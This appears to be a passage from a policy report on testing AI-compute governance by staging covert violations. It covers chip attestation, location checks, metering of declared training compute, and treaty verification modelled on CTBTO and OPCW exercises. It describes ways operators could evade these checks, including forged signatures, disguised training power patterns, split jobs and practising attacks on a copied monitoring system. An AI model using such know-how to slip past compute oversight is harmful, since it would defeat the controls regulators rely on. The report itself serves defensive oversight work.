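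Each reply looks valid on its own. The verifier will notice the problem only if its software compares every reply with those that other landmarks received in the previous half day. If different companies ran the servers in Asia and Europe, perhaps nobody would make the comparison, which is an argument for the centralised system that CSET recommends. Even when the software finds the duplicate, an employee may mistake it for a database error and delete one of the entries, which the control team should count as a miss.

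### Separating the chip from the network

The earlier template moved a chip from Malaysia to a building near Tokyo, close to a landmark server, which is probably easier to catch than most real smuggling. A regulator can't count on having trusted servers inside a prohibited country, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many of them near the borders of high-risk countries. A chip in a city 800 kilometres from the nearest landmark needs at least 8 milliseconds to reply through optical fibre. No server receives a suspiciously quick reply, so the only sign of the move is that replies to the server near the licensed data centre become slow.

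Some of the staged moves should therefore end far from any landmark. The detection rate for these moves will probably be lower than in Tokyo, but closer to the rate for real diversions. A move also has to be long enough for the timing method to detect. If timing can place a server only to within 44 kilometres, as in the B200 trial, it won't reveal a move across town, so the scenario for such a move should name inspectors as the people expected to catch it.

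Slow replies also make the result harder to interpret, because they depend on the network as much as on the chip. If enforcement misses a moved chip, a faulty landmark server or a change of route may have hidden the extra distance. If enforcement catches one, congestion may have caused the alert. The control team can check for these problems by also timing replies from an ordinary computer beside the test chip, on the same connection. If the computer's timings don't fit its real position either, the network or the landmark server is at fault.

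A lawful decoy that replies through a slow network produces the same first alert as a chip that has left its site. Analysts can't tell the two apart from timing alone, so someone has to visit the site or request the chip. A test that includes both cases shows whether analysts take that step or guess.

The control team also needs its own record of where the chip really was, which it could get from a hidden tracker. American authorities reportedly hid trackers in real shipments, and some were inside the servers as well as in the packaging, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). The test tracker should go inside the server, since the packaging may not stay with the chip.

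### A false report with a valid signature

The other four tests rely on the signature being genuine. In 2025 academic researchers forged attestations from commercial secure hardware. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any chip's signatures are affected.

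A regulator can stage the result of an undiscovered break, which is a false report that passes every check, even though it can't stage the break itself. How the report was forged makes no difference after that, because an inspector who visits will find the same empty rack whether the forger stole a key, bribed an employee or found a flaw in the mathematics. The procedure could have five steps.

1. The regulator installs 64 test chips, in eight servers, at a data centre with 2,000 chips. An invented company is the customer, and the chips do ordinary work for several months.
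2. The maker issues a test credential for each chip. This is a signing key with a certificate that makes its reports pass as that chip's.
3. The regulator moves the servers to its own warehouse in another country, with that country's consent.
4. The verifier keeps receiving signed reports that the chips are in the data centre and running approved software.
5. The control team waits up to 180 days for someone to open a case.

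The verifier should accept the reports, because they are valid by its rules. Only a source that doesn't depend on the signature can reveal the evasion. Cankaya recommends designing verification so that it never relies on a single chain of trust, and this test shows whether an agency has done so.

Inspection is the most direct source, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with links to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers replaced real ones that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work and, for stronger proof, to get an attestation from a chip that is switched on. In this test the attestations are false, so the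 inspector has to confirm that they come from the machine in the rack. The inspector can do this simply by switching the machine off and seeing whether the attestations stop.

The regulator could leave an empty rack in some tests and dummy servers in others. An inspector who checks 50 of the 2,000 at random has about an 80% chance of picking at least one of the 64 missing chips.

Random return requests are another check that doesn't rely on the signature. If BIS asks for 1% of all chips each year, it has a 27% chance of asking for at least one of the 64 within six months. The warehouse should be far enough away that the invented company can't fetch a requested chip in time.

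A registry can expose the false reports if a serial number turns up somewhere else. The regulator could plant this clue by sending one of the chips for repair from the country where the warehouse is. Someone ought to ask why a chip reporting from one country needs repair in another. There may currently be little to compare, because BIS's licence and export records show total shipments, not what a site holds now. Only data centres with a special authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which is why the deadline is 180 days. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but wouldn't require it. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, which would make this test more useful.

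A building's electricity records can help reveal missing chips only when many are gone. Eight servers draw roughly 80 kilowatts at full load, or 0.4% of the power of a 20-megawatt data centre. A meter on the rack would show their loss at once, but the building's bill wouldn't. Losing 2,000 chips from the same building would cut its power draw by about 2.5 megawatts, or an eighth of the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but reports finding no published study of its false-alarm rate in detecting AI training.

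### Checks that don't use the maker's key

The B200 location trial worked without a key from the maker. Another method, tested in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), identifies the chip itself by having its parts race to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which part wins each round, so the order of winners differs from chip to chip. The verifier records the results before the chip is sold and repeats the race later. Each check uses a new random number, as in attestation.

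Tee and Happel tried this on 24 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, with 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. It is unknown whether the results hold up in a large fleet, after years of use or in a hot room. If 1.2% of lawful chips failed the check, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 1,200 false alarms in every round.

The method is also less suited to measuring distance than to checking identity. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel warn that any variation in that time could hide a longer signal path. A 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 kilometres and back.

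They expect the method to need several rounds of attack and repair. The staged false report would test it well, because the report would carry a valid signature but the wrong fingerprint. It would also show whether analysts act on a mismatch when every older check has passed.

### Scoring the false report

The regulator should work out in advance how many of these breaches it expects enforcement to catch. Suppose inspectors visit 10% of data centres in any six months. Their chance of finding the missing chips is then 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. With the 27% chance from return requests, the total is

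1 − (0.92 × 0.73) = 33%

Enforcement would thus miss two-thirds of these breaches even if everyone did their jobs perfectly. The remedy would be more inspections and return requests, since better training doesn't help when no one checks. But if the measured detection rate were only 10%, something other than the rarity of checks would probably be wrong.

The control team should record separately whether anyone noticed a disagreement between the inspection and the system, and how they explained it. For example, an inspector may report that eight servers are missing, and an analyst may reply that the system shows them online. If the analyst then concludes that the inspector visited the wrong room and closes the case, the breach counts as a miss. This result would be valuable because it would show that the agency trusts signatures too much, which none of the other four breaches can reveal.

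### The danger of test credentials

The obvious objection is that a means of issuing false reports is dangerous, since a thief could use it to hide smuggled chips and a corrupt official could sell it. The chip maker can already issue false reports because it controls the certificates, but a testing programme would make this routine and involve more people.

To limit what a thief could do, each credential should work for only one test chip, and the maker's root key should never leave the maker. Someone who stole all 64 credentials could then make at most 64 other chips pose as test chips without creating duplicates, a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have reportedly moved.

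The procedure for issuing credentials is a bigger danger, because someone who controlled it could create as many credentials as they liked. It should require approval from one person at the maker and another outside BIS, and have a fixed annual limit. Huizenga's text would let Commerce demand information from chip makers for its records, but it wouldn't let Commerce demand false certificates. The regulator would need the maker's agreement or a separate law to get those.

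Credentials should also expire, but a six-month certificate would stand out among certificates that last for years. The certificate can have an ordinary expiry date if the device that holds the key stops signing after the test. The maker should then revoke the certificate through its normal process. Someone outside the control team should confirm the revocation when the register entry is opened, in case the team forgets.

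The signing device should log every report it signs. At one report an hour, the log will have 4,320 entries after 180 days. If the verifier has accepted 4,350 reports from that identity over the same period, someone else may have a copy of the key, and the control team should stop every test that uses credentials until it can explain the difference.

A defendant whose chip was reported in a prohibited country could exploit the programme by claiming in court that BIS had forged the report. To rebut this claim, BIS should announce that test credentials exist, publish the annual limit, and enter each credential in the sealed register before use. Prosecutors could then show that no test credential covered the defendant's chip.

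The regulator can often run the test without credentials. Because the verifier is expected to accept the false report, the control team could let the verifier's software record the missing chips as present without any signed report. Inspectors, registry staff and analysts would face the same discrepancy. The change would need strict access controls and its own log, but a thief couldn't use it to sign anything. The regulator could sensibly start with this version and ask the maker for credentials only when the verifier has a second check, such as chip fingerprints, that also needs testing.

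## Testing whether metering catches unreported computing

A chip can pass every attestation and location check while its operator does far more computing than it declares. A regulator can test whether metering would reveal this by running a job of known size, understating that size in the declaration by a set amount, and seeing whether anyone notices.

This test requires a reporting rule that the testers can break. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that both relied on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The tests below therefore assume a licence that requires large customers to declare how much computing their jobs use and the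 data centre to meter it.

### A job of known size

Suppose an invented company rents 1,000 chips for a day. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100, and the job uses 40% of it. The total is

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²² operations

The control team can calculate this figure from the program. It can't take the figure from the meter, because the meter is part of what the team is testing. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A model with 10 billion parameters that processes 576 billion tokens therefore needs about 3.5 × 10²² operations. Some programs repeat calculations to save memory, so the team has to check that its count and the meter's either both include the repeats or both leave them out.

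The company then declares 3.1 × 10²² operations, which leaves out 10%.

### Setting the alarm

Suppose the meter's daily error has a standard deviation of 5% of the job, and the alarm goes off when the reading exceeds the declaration by more than 10% of the job. An honest declaration sets it off only if the meter reads more than two standard deviations too high, which happens about 2.3% of the time. If the declaration omits 10% of the job, the average gap between reading and declaration equals the alarm threshold, so the alarm catches the omission half the time.

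A regulator that stages only omissions of 10% will therefore measure a detection rate of about 50% even if everyone does their job perfectly. An omission of 20% is a better test of the people, because the meter should detect it 97.7% of the time.

Averaging over n days reduces the standard deviation of the random error from 5% to 5% / √n, so four days halve it to 2.5%. This helps catch a 10% omission only if the regulator also lowers the alarm threshold. If the threshold stays at 10%, the average is still equally likely to fall above or below it.

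| Reading | Alarm set at | False alarms | 10% omission caught | 20% omission caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10% | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Average of four days | 10% | 0.003% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| Average of four days | 5% | 2.3% | 97.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Very long average, partly systematic error | 8% | 2.3% | 69% | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that part of the meter's error is the same every day. This fixed part has a standard deviation of 4%, and the part that varies from day to day has one of 3%, for a combined 5% (4² + 3² = 5²). Averaging removes the daily part, but the fixed part remains however long the regulator watches. To keep false alarms at 2.3%, the regulator can't set the alarm below 8%, and even at that level it will miss 31% of the 10% omissions.

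False alarms also add up across a large register. If 100,000 chips work in groups of 1,000 and the regulator compares every group's reading with its declaration daily, a false alarm rate of 2.3% produces about 830 false alarms a year. Averaging the readings over four days, with the alarm still set at 10%, would produce about one false alarm every three or four years if the error is random, and would catch 97.7% of omissions of 15%. Averaging seems better unless small omissions matter a great deal.

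### What a power meter can measure

The obvious meter to use is one on the electricity supply, because the operator can't alter its readings from inside the chip. Its main error is systematic, so metering for longer doesn't reduce it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an NVIDIA A100 chip used per operation and found that the most energy-intensive kind of arithmetic took about 25 times as much as the least. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a small number of energy-intensive operations or a much larger number of operations that each use less energy.

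They calculated that, in the worst case, a perfect power meter would fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity, meaning the most work it could do in the period using the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. This limit is deliberately pessimistic and real hardware may not reach it, but they constructed a schedule that hid 0.41 times the chip's capacity. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work and observe how the chip is operating, the limit falls to as little as 0.059 times capacity.

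In the reference job, the 1,000 chips could have done 8.6 × 10²² operations at full speed. If they behave like the A100, a limit of 0.059 allows about 5 × 10²¹ hidden operations, or 15% of the job. So even under the tightest conditions, the power meter isn't guaranteed to expose a clever cheat who leaves 10% of the job unreported. It may still expose a naive cheat, whose energy use is typical for the declared work.

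A meter inside the chip could count operations directly. The H100 already has such counters, but they were built for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari found no working prototype of a secure version, and cites an estimate that one would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

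The worked example therefore assumes a better meter, with 5% error, than any a regulator can now rely on against a skilled cheat. Regulators could still start testing with existing power meters and billing records at data centres that agree to take part. Planting a large omission of the kind a naive cheat would make would at least show whether anyone compares the readings with the declarations.

### Auditing a sample of records

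A regulator can also check individual records. Suppose the system writes one record per chip per day, and auditors check a random 0.1% of them. For 100,000 chips, that is 100 checks a day. If a cheat falsifies k records, the chance that the auditors draw at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ

The reference job produces 1,000 records. If all are false, the auditors have a 63% chance of drawing at least one. If the job runs for three days, it produces 3,000 false records and the chance rises to 95%. The total number of records hardly affects these chances, so a cheat gains nothing by hiding false records among millions of true ones.

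The operator must not be able to rewrite a record after learning that the verifier has picked it. Cankaya proposes devices on the data centre's network links that send the verifier a fingerprint of all traffic as it passes. The operator keeps the underlying data and a list of what each part was for. When the verifier picks a sample, a secure computer inside the data centre checks the data against the fingerprints and repeats the declared calculation. Missing or altered data counts as a failed check, while a repeated calculation that doesn't match the original answer leads to an investigation.

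The 63% and 95% assume that an auditor who checks a false record always recognises it. If auditors recognise a share r of the false records they check, the chance of catching the cheat is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × r)ᵏ

With r at 50%, the figures fall to 39% and 78%. Even these figures assume that each falsified record gives the auditors an independent chance to detect the falsification. If they recognise some methods of falsification every time and others never, checking more records falsified by the same method won't help. A cheat who happens to pick a method they never recognise can falsify any number of records without being caught.

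To measure r with planted records, the control team has to secretly add them to the auditors' sample and count how many the auditors recognise as false. If the team only left 20 false records among millions, the auditors would have just a 2% chance of drawing even one. The team should test the random draw separately, by checking that the selection software picks every site about as often as it should.

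For records of a finished model in use, r could in principle be close to 100%. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs on AI chips matched exactly when the chip model, software and other settings were the same, except in a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Many engineers had assumed that rounding made the results vary slightly each time, which would give a cheat an excuse for small mismatches. The main extra record the operator would need to keep is the number of requests the chip was processing together at each step. These experiments did not cover training, so a regulator can't assume that auditors would recognise false training records as reliably.

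### Four breaches to stage

Sampling finds false records, but someone cheating can also leave records out or describe a job misleadingly. The table lists four breaches and the trace each should leave.

| Staged breach | Expected trace | Caught if |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted job | Meter readings or network traffic that no declared job explains | The regulator opens a case about undeclared computing |
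| One large job declared as several small ones | Related jobs from one customer whose total exceeds the limit | Someone adds them together and asks the customer to explain |
| Training declared as use of a finished model | A power or activity pattern typical of training | The regulator questions the declared purpose |
| Unregistered chips | No reports at all, but an unusual electricity load | Someone asks to inspect the site |

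An omitted job leaves no record to sample, so detecting it depends on measurements that the operator doesn't control. A power meter can expose a large omission if the operator does nothing to disguise it. Cankaya's network devices would also help, because the operator would have to explain all the traffic that left its servers. But nobody has yet shown that this can be done in a working data centre, where much of the traffic has nothing to do with AI jobs.

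**Split jobs.** A cloud provider can spot a divided job fairly easily if all the parts run in its own data centres, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that this is much harder when a customer uses several providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report large jobs to a central body, which would add up each customer's computing. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, providers would report jobs of 10²⁴ or more. The body would combine jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run side by side and exchange a lot of data.

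Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the parts can train with almost no communication, though they considered this unproven for the largest models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less reassuring. It reports that developers trained one model, INTELLECT-1, over the internet with its parts synchronising only once every 38 minutes. The method also relies on knowing who the customer is, and GAO's invented companies show how easily identity checks can fail. Seferis and Fist support their proposal with argument rather than a trial, so staged jobs could provide the first empirical evidence.

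At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a full-size test job of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million, while the reference job would cost $48,000. The regulator could instead give the test company a licence with a limit of 10²² operations and declare the reference job as four jobs of 8.6 × 10²¹ operations each. A few ordinary customers would need similar licences, or the low limit would reveal the test.

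**Disguised training.** The evidence is best for this breach. Training usually alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole data centre. Given five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they tried escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment, training with this disguise also took 93% more computing to get the same result.

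These figures give the false-alarm rate that Ansari couldn't find in April, but only for simulated data centres. In real ones, other regular loads, including some lawful uses of finished models, could look like training, so they would make good decoys.

Readings from the chips themselves give similar results. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the power, temperature and activity readings that NVIDIA chips already provide. Its software classified 98.2% of cases correctly across nine chip models, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised cases. It also wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training jobs. At that rate, a single check of 100,000 chips, all doing lawful work other than training, would flag about 3,060 of them. The method needs readings that an operator can't falsify, which existing chips don't guarantee. *Workload Identification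 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) avoids that problem by using signals from the power supply, and tests them against four kinds of disguise.

Metering can't detect an unregistered chip that never reports, so the regulator has to look for it in other ways. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined whether electricity companies could find small hidden sites with the equivalent of 16 to 2,048 H100s. Even the smallest uses about 20 times as much power as a household, so it couldn't run on a home's electricity meter. On a business meter, an undisguised site stands out because its load is high day and night. For disguised sites, the data can only reduce the number of premises inspectors would have to visit.

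A regulator could test whether metering catches unreported computing by installing 16 unregistered test chips in an ordinary rented unit and giving the authorities 90 days to ask about them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect intelligence agencies to help with such searches, but think small amounts of unregistered computing would probably remain. They consider this tolerable because the most powerful models need far more chips. Missing a 16-chip site is therefore much less worrying than missing one with 2,000 chips.

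### A year of tests for 100,000 chips

A regulator with 100,000 governed chips on its register could stage 30 violations a quarter, along with 10 lawful decoys. It would draw the dates at random and avoid testing the same data centre twice in a quarter.

| Technique | Violations each quarter | Decoys each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 5 with unapproved software, 3 silent chips, 2 duplicate identities | 3 lawful software updates not yet on the approved list |
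| Location | 5 chips moved near a landmark server, 5 moved far from one | 4 chips in their licensed place on slow networks |
| Metering | 6 omissions of 20%, 4 training jobs declared as use of a finished model | 3 correctly declared jobs with a power cycle like that of training |

The metering jobs would use 250 chips for four days. They would do as much computing as the reference job, cost the same, and allow four-day averages. At a data centre with thousands of chips, the regulator needs readings for the test company's racks, because a 20% omission from one customer's job would be too small to detect in the building's total.

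In the earlier example of 2,000 alerts a year, sending all 120 staged violations to analysts would raise the share of alerts that are violations from 0.5% to about 6%, enough to distort the result. The control team should therefore let 10 of each quarter's 30 staged violations, chosen at random, reach the analysts. It intercepts the alerts from the other 20, which test only the automatic checks. Together with the decoys, this keeps the share to about 2.4%. The software that intercepts alerts could also hide real smuggling, so it should intercept only alerts from chips listed in the sealed test register and log every alert it stops.

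An alarm is raised at three or more misses out of ten. This rule applies separately to the automatic checks for each of the three techniques and to the ten cases that reach analysts, making four alarms in all. If a healthy system misses 5% of violations, the four alarms together will produce a false alarm about once every five years. A new system may well miss more than 5%, and an alarm in the first quarter would then be a true one.

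This rule excludes five other tests each year because even a healthy system could miss many of them: one false report with a valid signature, two split jobs and two unregistered sites. The control team deposits 50 sealed entries a quarter and fills the unused ones with "no test".

The programme needs about 12 full-time staff: three on the control team, five testers, two engineers, a statistician and a lawyer. The testers know only about their own tests. Every figure in the budget below is an assumption.

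| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test chips | 20 eight-chip servers at $400,000, replaced every four years | $2.0 million |
| Hosting | $25,000 per server | $0.5 million |
| Rented computing | 52 jobs, including decoys, of 24,000 chip-hours at $2 | $2.5 million |
| Moving chips | 40 moves at $15,000 | $0.6 million |
| Staff | 12 people at $200,000 | $2.4 million |
| Outside tester | Repeats 12 tests at $50,000 | $0.6 million |
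| Other tests | 5 at $60,000 | $0.3 million |
| Total | | $8.9 million |

That is about 2% of the budget requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 and, if each registered chip is worth $50,000, about 0.2% of the chips' total value. Cankaya suggests that a whole verification system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so testing would take up a modest part of that. The total depends most on the price of rented computing, and would be $11.4 million at $4 per chip-hour.

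The regulator should decide before the first test what each outcome triggers.

| Outcome in a quarter | What it triggers |
|---|---|
| Up to two misses out of ten | The control team records where each case stopped, and testing continues |
| Three or more misses by one automatic check | Engineers examine that check within a week |
| Three or more misses among the cases that reach analysts | A second analyst reviews every alert that the first one dismisses, until the regulator finds the cause |
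| Ten misses out of ten | The regulator stops treating a clean record from that check as evidence of compliance, and orders extra inspections |
| Three or more decoys reported as violations | The regulator reviews recent accusations against lawful operators |
| Analysts recognise more than one test in five | The control team pauses the tests that reach analysts and improves the disguise |
| A miss in one of the five other tests | The regulator compares it with the detection rate it expected, and decides whether more inspections are worth the cost |

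If a year passes without a miss, the 40 cases that reached analysts show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for violations like these is below about 7%. Showing that it is below 1% would take more than seven years without a miss at the same pace.

The programme can start small. Attestation and location tests could begin as soon as the law requires those checks and the regulator has authority to stage breaches. Until secure meters exist, the metering tests could run at a few volunteer data centres, where the rented computing would cost much less than $2.5 million.

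## Staging violations under an agreement between rival states

A national regulator can write tests into an operator's licence and permit its own staff to break a rule, but it has no such powers over another country. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit large training runs, and each lets the other install monitoring equipment in its data centres. Each government will want to know whether its equipment, analysts and inspectors would catch the other cheating, but staging a breach to test them is much harder than it would be at home.

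An undeclared training run breaks the treaty even if it is a test, so the treaty has to permit tests and limit their size. The limit can be low, since twenty runs as large as the earlier reference job would total 7 × 10²³ operations, or 0.7% of a single run of 10²⁶ operations.

Testers also can't enter in secret. Treaty inspectors arrive on visas and work under escort. If an American agent slipped into a Chinese data centre to plant a violation, China would treat the agent as a spy and could reasonably accuse the United States of trying to frame it. So the test has to happen either with the host country's help or somewhere else.

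A government caught in a real breach may claim it was a test, so both sides should hold the list of fingerprints from the sealed test register.

### Searching for a fake nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force yet, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already rehearses inspections. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes a five-week exercise in Jordan in 2014. A fictional country, Alluvia, accused its neighbour Maridia of an underground nuclear test after sensors recorded a magnitude 4 tremor and traces of the radioactive gas xenon-133. Forty inspectors had to search 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows. They began with flights, visual searches and seismic sensors, marked 29 areas of interest, and soon concentrated on two. At one, an old quarry, gas from the soil contained xenon and argon isotopes that strongly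 suggested a nuclear explosion.

The specialists who played Maridia were as uncooperative as a real government might be. They closed part of the quarry to inspectors and delayed the drilling machines for a few days. They also had an innocent explanation for everything, attributing the tremor to an earthquake, the xenon to a medical isotope plant, and some radioactive iodine to a spill during a groundwater study. A control team kept everyone within the scenario, and a separate team evaluated the inspectors.

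Everyone knew this was an exercise. The only things hidden from the inspectors were where the evidence was and what it would show, and they could guess that an exercise four years in preparation would include signs of a nuclear explosion. Afterwards the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, said it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us" (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, 2014). One success in one attempt doesn't support that claim, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. An exercise in which Maridia was innocent would be just as useful, because it would show whether inspectors can clear a country. The exercise also left out the treaty's last step, in which the member states decide what the inspectors' findings mean.

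The next exercise was due in Sri Lanka in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, but it began only in October 2026, in Namibia. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts and was to run until 20 November. The results don't seem to be public yet. According to Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, an outside task force wrote the scenario, which was to be peer-reviewed, and the organisers planned events to speed up or disrupt the inspectors' work.

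The Namibian exercise used artificial data and no nuclear material, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026), so staging it broke no rule. But artificial data, like a fake signal added to LIGO's recordings, can't show whether the sensors would detect a real signal. Chip tests can be more realistic, because a small undeclared training run does no harm.

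The long gaps between exercises are a bigger weakness. The CTBTO held them in 2008, 2014 and 2026. A fault arising during the 12-year gap between the last two would go unnoticed for six years on average, even if the next exercise were certain to expose it. Summers and Bramnik's comparison shows that neither of the first two exercises included drilling, one of the techniques the treaty permits.

### Laboratories that rivals share

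The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tests much more often. Laboratories that want to keep their official designation must prove their skills every calendar year. In a test that ended in March 2026, 25 laboratories had to identify seven chemicals in samples prepared by a South Korean laboratory (OPCW, 2026). Twelve got the top grade, including laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

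A laboratory has to name each chemical and also supply data that prove it is there. Together the 25 laboratories named 170 of the 175 chemicals they could have found (97%), but proved the presence of only 147 (84%). A Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals, proved none, and got the lowest grade awarded in that test. This rule is sensible for a treaty, because an accusation without proof may do more harm than good. False alarms count against a laboratory even more heavily. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there gets an F (OPCW 2025), and three of 22 laboratories failed a test for this reason (OPCW 2010).

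These are open tests, in which the laboratories are blind only to the contents of the samples. The OPCW's handling of real samples is closer to a blind test. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a real sample arrives in one of three unmarked containers, and the other two hold a control sample and a blank. The laboratory doesn't know which is which, so each real case also tests whether the laboratory is working properly. A chip agreement could copy this by sending auditors three unmarked records at a time: the one to be checked, one known to be false and one known to be true.

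The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also relies on outside laboratories. One of them, at the Czech research centre CV Řež, reports coming second of 26 laboratories in a French-run comparison of measurement accuracy held between 2007 and 2009. This was also an open test. Little public information seems to exist about how the IAEA's laboratories do on blind samples.

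| Practice | Do those tested know it is a test? | What they are blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test exercises | Yes | Where the evidence is and what it shows |
| OPCW proficiency tests | Yes | Which chemicals the samples contain |
| OPCW real cases | They know that checks are included | Which container holds the real sample |
| Comparisons between nuclear laboratories | Yes | The correct measurements |

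None of these practices is a covert test, so they say little about ordinary vigilance.

### Three ways to test AI monitoring

A government could run tests at home by building a copy of the monitoring system in one of its own data centres, staging breaches there, and sending the alerts to the analysts who watch the rival. The alerts would look as if they came from the rival's sites. To make sure the equipment is identical, the two governments could buy it in one batch and draw lots to decide which units go to the rival's data centres and which stay at home.

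Tests that a state runs at home can be fully covert, and the rival learns nothing from them. However, they can't show how the equipment works in the rival's buildings or how quickly the rival would admit inspectors. They also carry a risk that tests of domestic enforcement don't, because an analyst's report of a staged breach could lead to a diplomatic accusation. A senior member of the control team therefore has to see every such report before it reaches ministers.

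Neutral-site tests would be more like the exercise in Jordan. An international body would run a small monitored data centre in a country that both sides accept, stage breaches there, and score both sides' inspectors. This is probably the most expensive arrangement. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts the cost of the Namibian exercise at N$150 million (roughly US$9 million), about what the national programme described earlier would cost per year.

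Rivals have accepted something similar in chemistry. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that a Chinese military laboratory evaluated the answers of 22 laboratories, including Livermore, in an OPCW test. But a government may be much less willing to let a rival see which kinds of cheating its monitors miss.

In a joint secret test, the host country would stage a breach at a real monitored site. A few officials in both governments would know about it, but the inspectors on duty would not. This is the cheapest and most realistic option, but the host sees whether inspectors turn up, so it learns the result as soon as the tester does. The host also has a reason to make the breach easy to catch, because a rival that catches every staged breach will think its monitoring is better than it is. The country whose inspectors are being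 tested should therefore write the scenario, choose the site and date at random, and measure the size of the breach independently. Listing the test chips by serial number would keep the host from adding a few thousand more and calling them part of the test.

| | Home tests | Neutral-site tests | Joint secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Analysts don't know; nor does the rival | Inspectors know it is a test, but not what is staged | Inspectors don't know; some officials in both countries do |
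| Cost | Medium: a copy of the system | High: a separate site and staff | Low: existing sites |
| What the rival learns | Nothing directly | Whatever the neutral body reports | Whether each staged breach was caught |
| What remains untested | The rival's sites and its cooperation | Ordinary vigilance and the real sites | Anything the host won't agree to stage |

Knowing the test results for each kind of breach would help a cheat much more than knowing the overall detection rate. Suppose there are 12 kinds of breach, and the monitors always catch ten and never catch the other two. A cheat who picks one at random has a 1 in 6 chance of success, and publishing the overall detection rate of 83% doesn't change that. But a cheat who knows the result for each kind can succeed every time. Even three joint secret tests, each of a different kind chosen at random, would have a 45% chance of revealing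 at least one of the two gaps.

The tested country also learns about the gap, so the danger lasts until the fault is repaired. This suggests that a government should first run tests at home and fix what it misses, then use joint secret tests only for breaches it reliably catches at home. A miss in a joint test would then probably mean a problem at the rival's site, which the rival may already know about.

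Home tests don't remove the danger, though. Cankaya, who proposed a way to check AI computing between distrustful states, points out that a cheat can also build a copy of the system. It could practise attacks on the copy in secret and use only those that work.

### Fraud, fault or software error

Most alarms under such an agreement would have innocent causes. In Cankaya's design, both sides repeat the sampled calculations on their own trusted computers, but they still can't tell from a mismatch what caused it, which he calls the attribution problem. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but a cheat could blame the equipment if every excuse were accepted.

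Rivals are quick to suspect each other even when little is at stake. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in Snezhinsk, Russia, for a paper exercise in which each side hid a simulated nuclear explosion for the other to find. Each side found the other's explosion, but when the Americans had genuine difficulty producing data, the Russian inspectors thought they were stalling.

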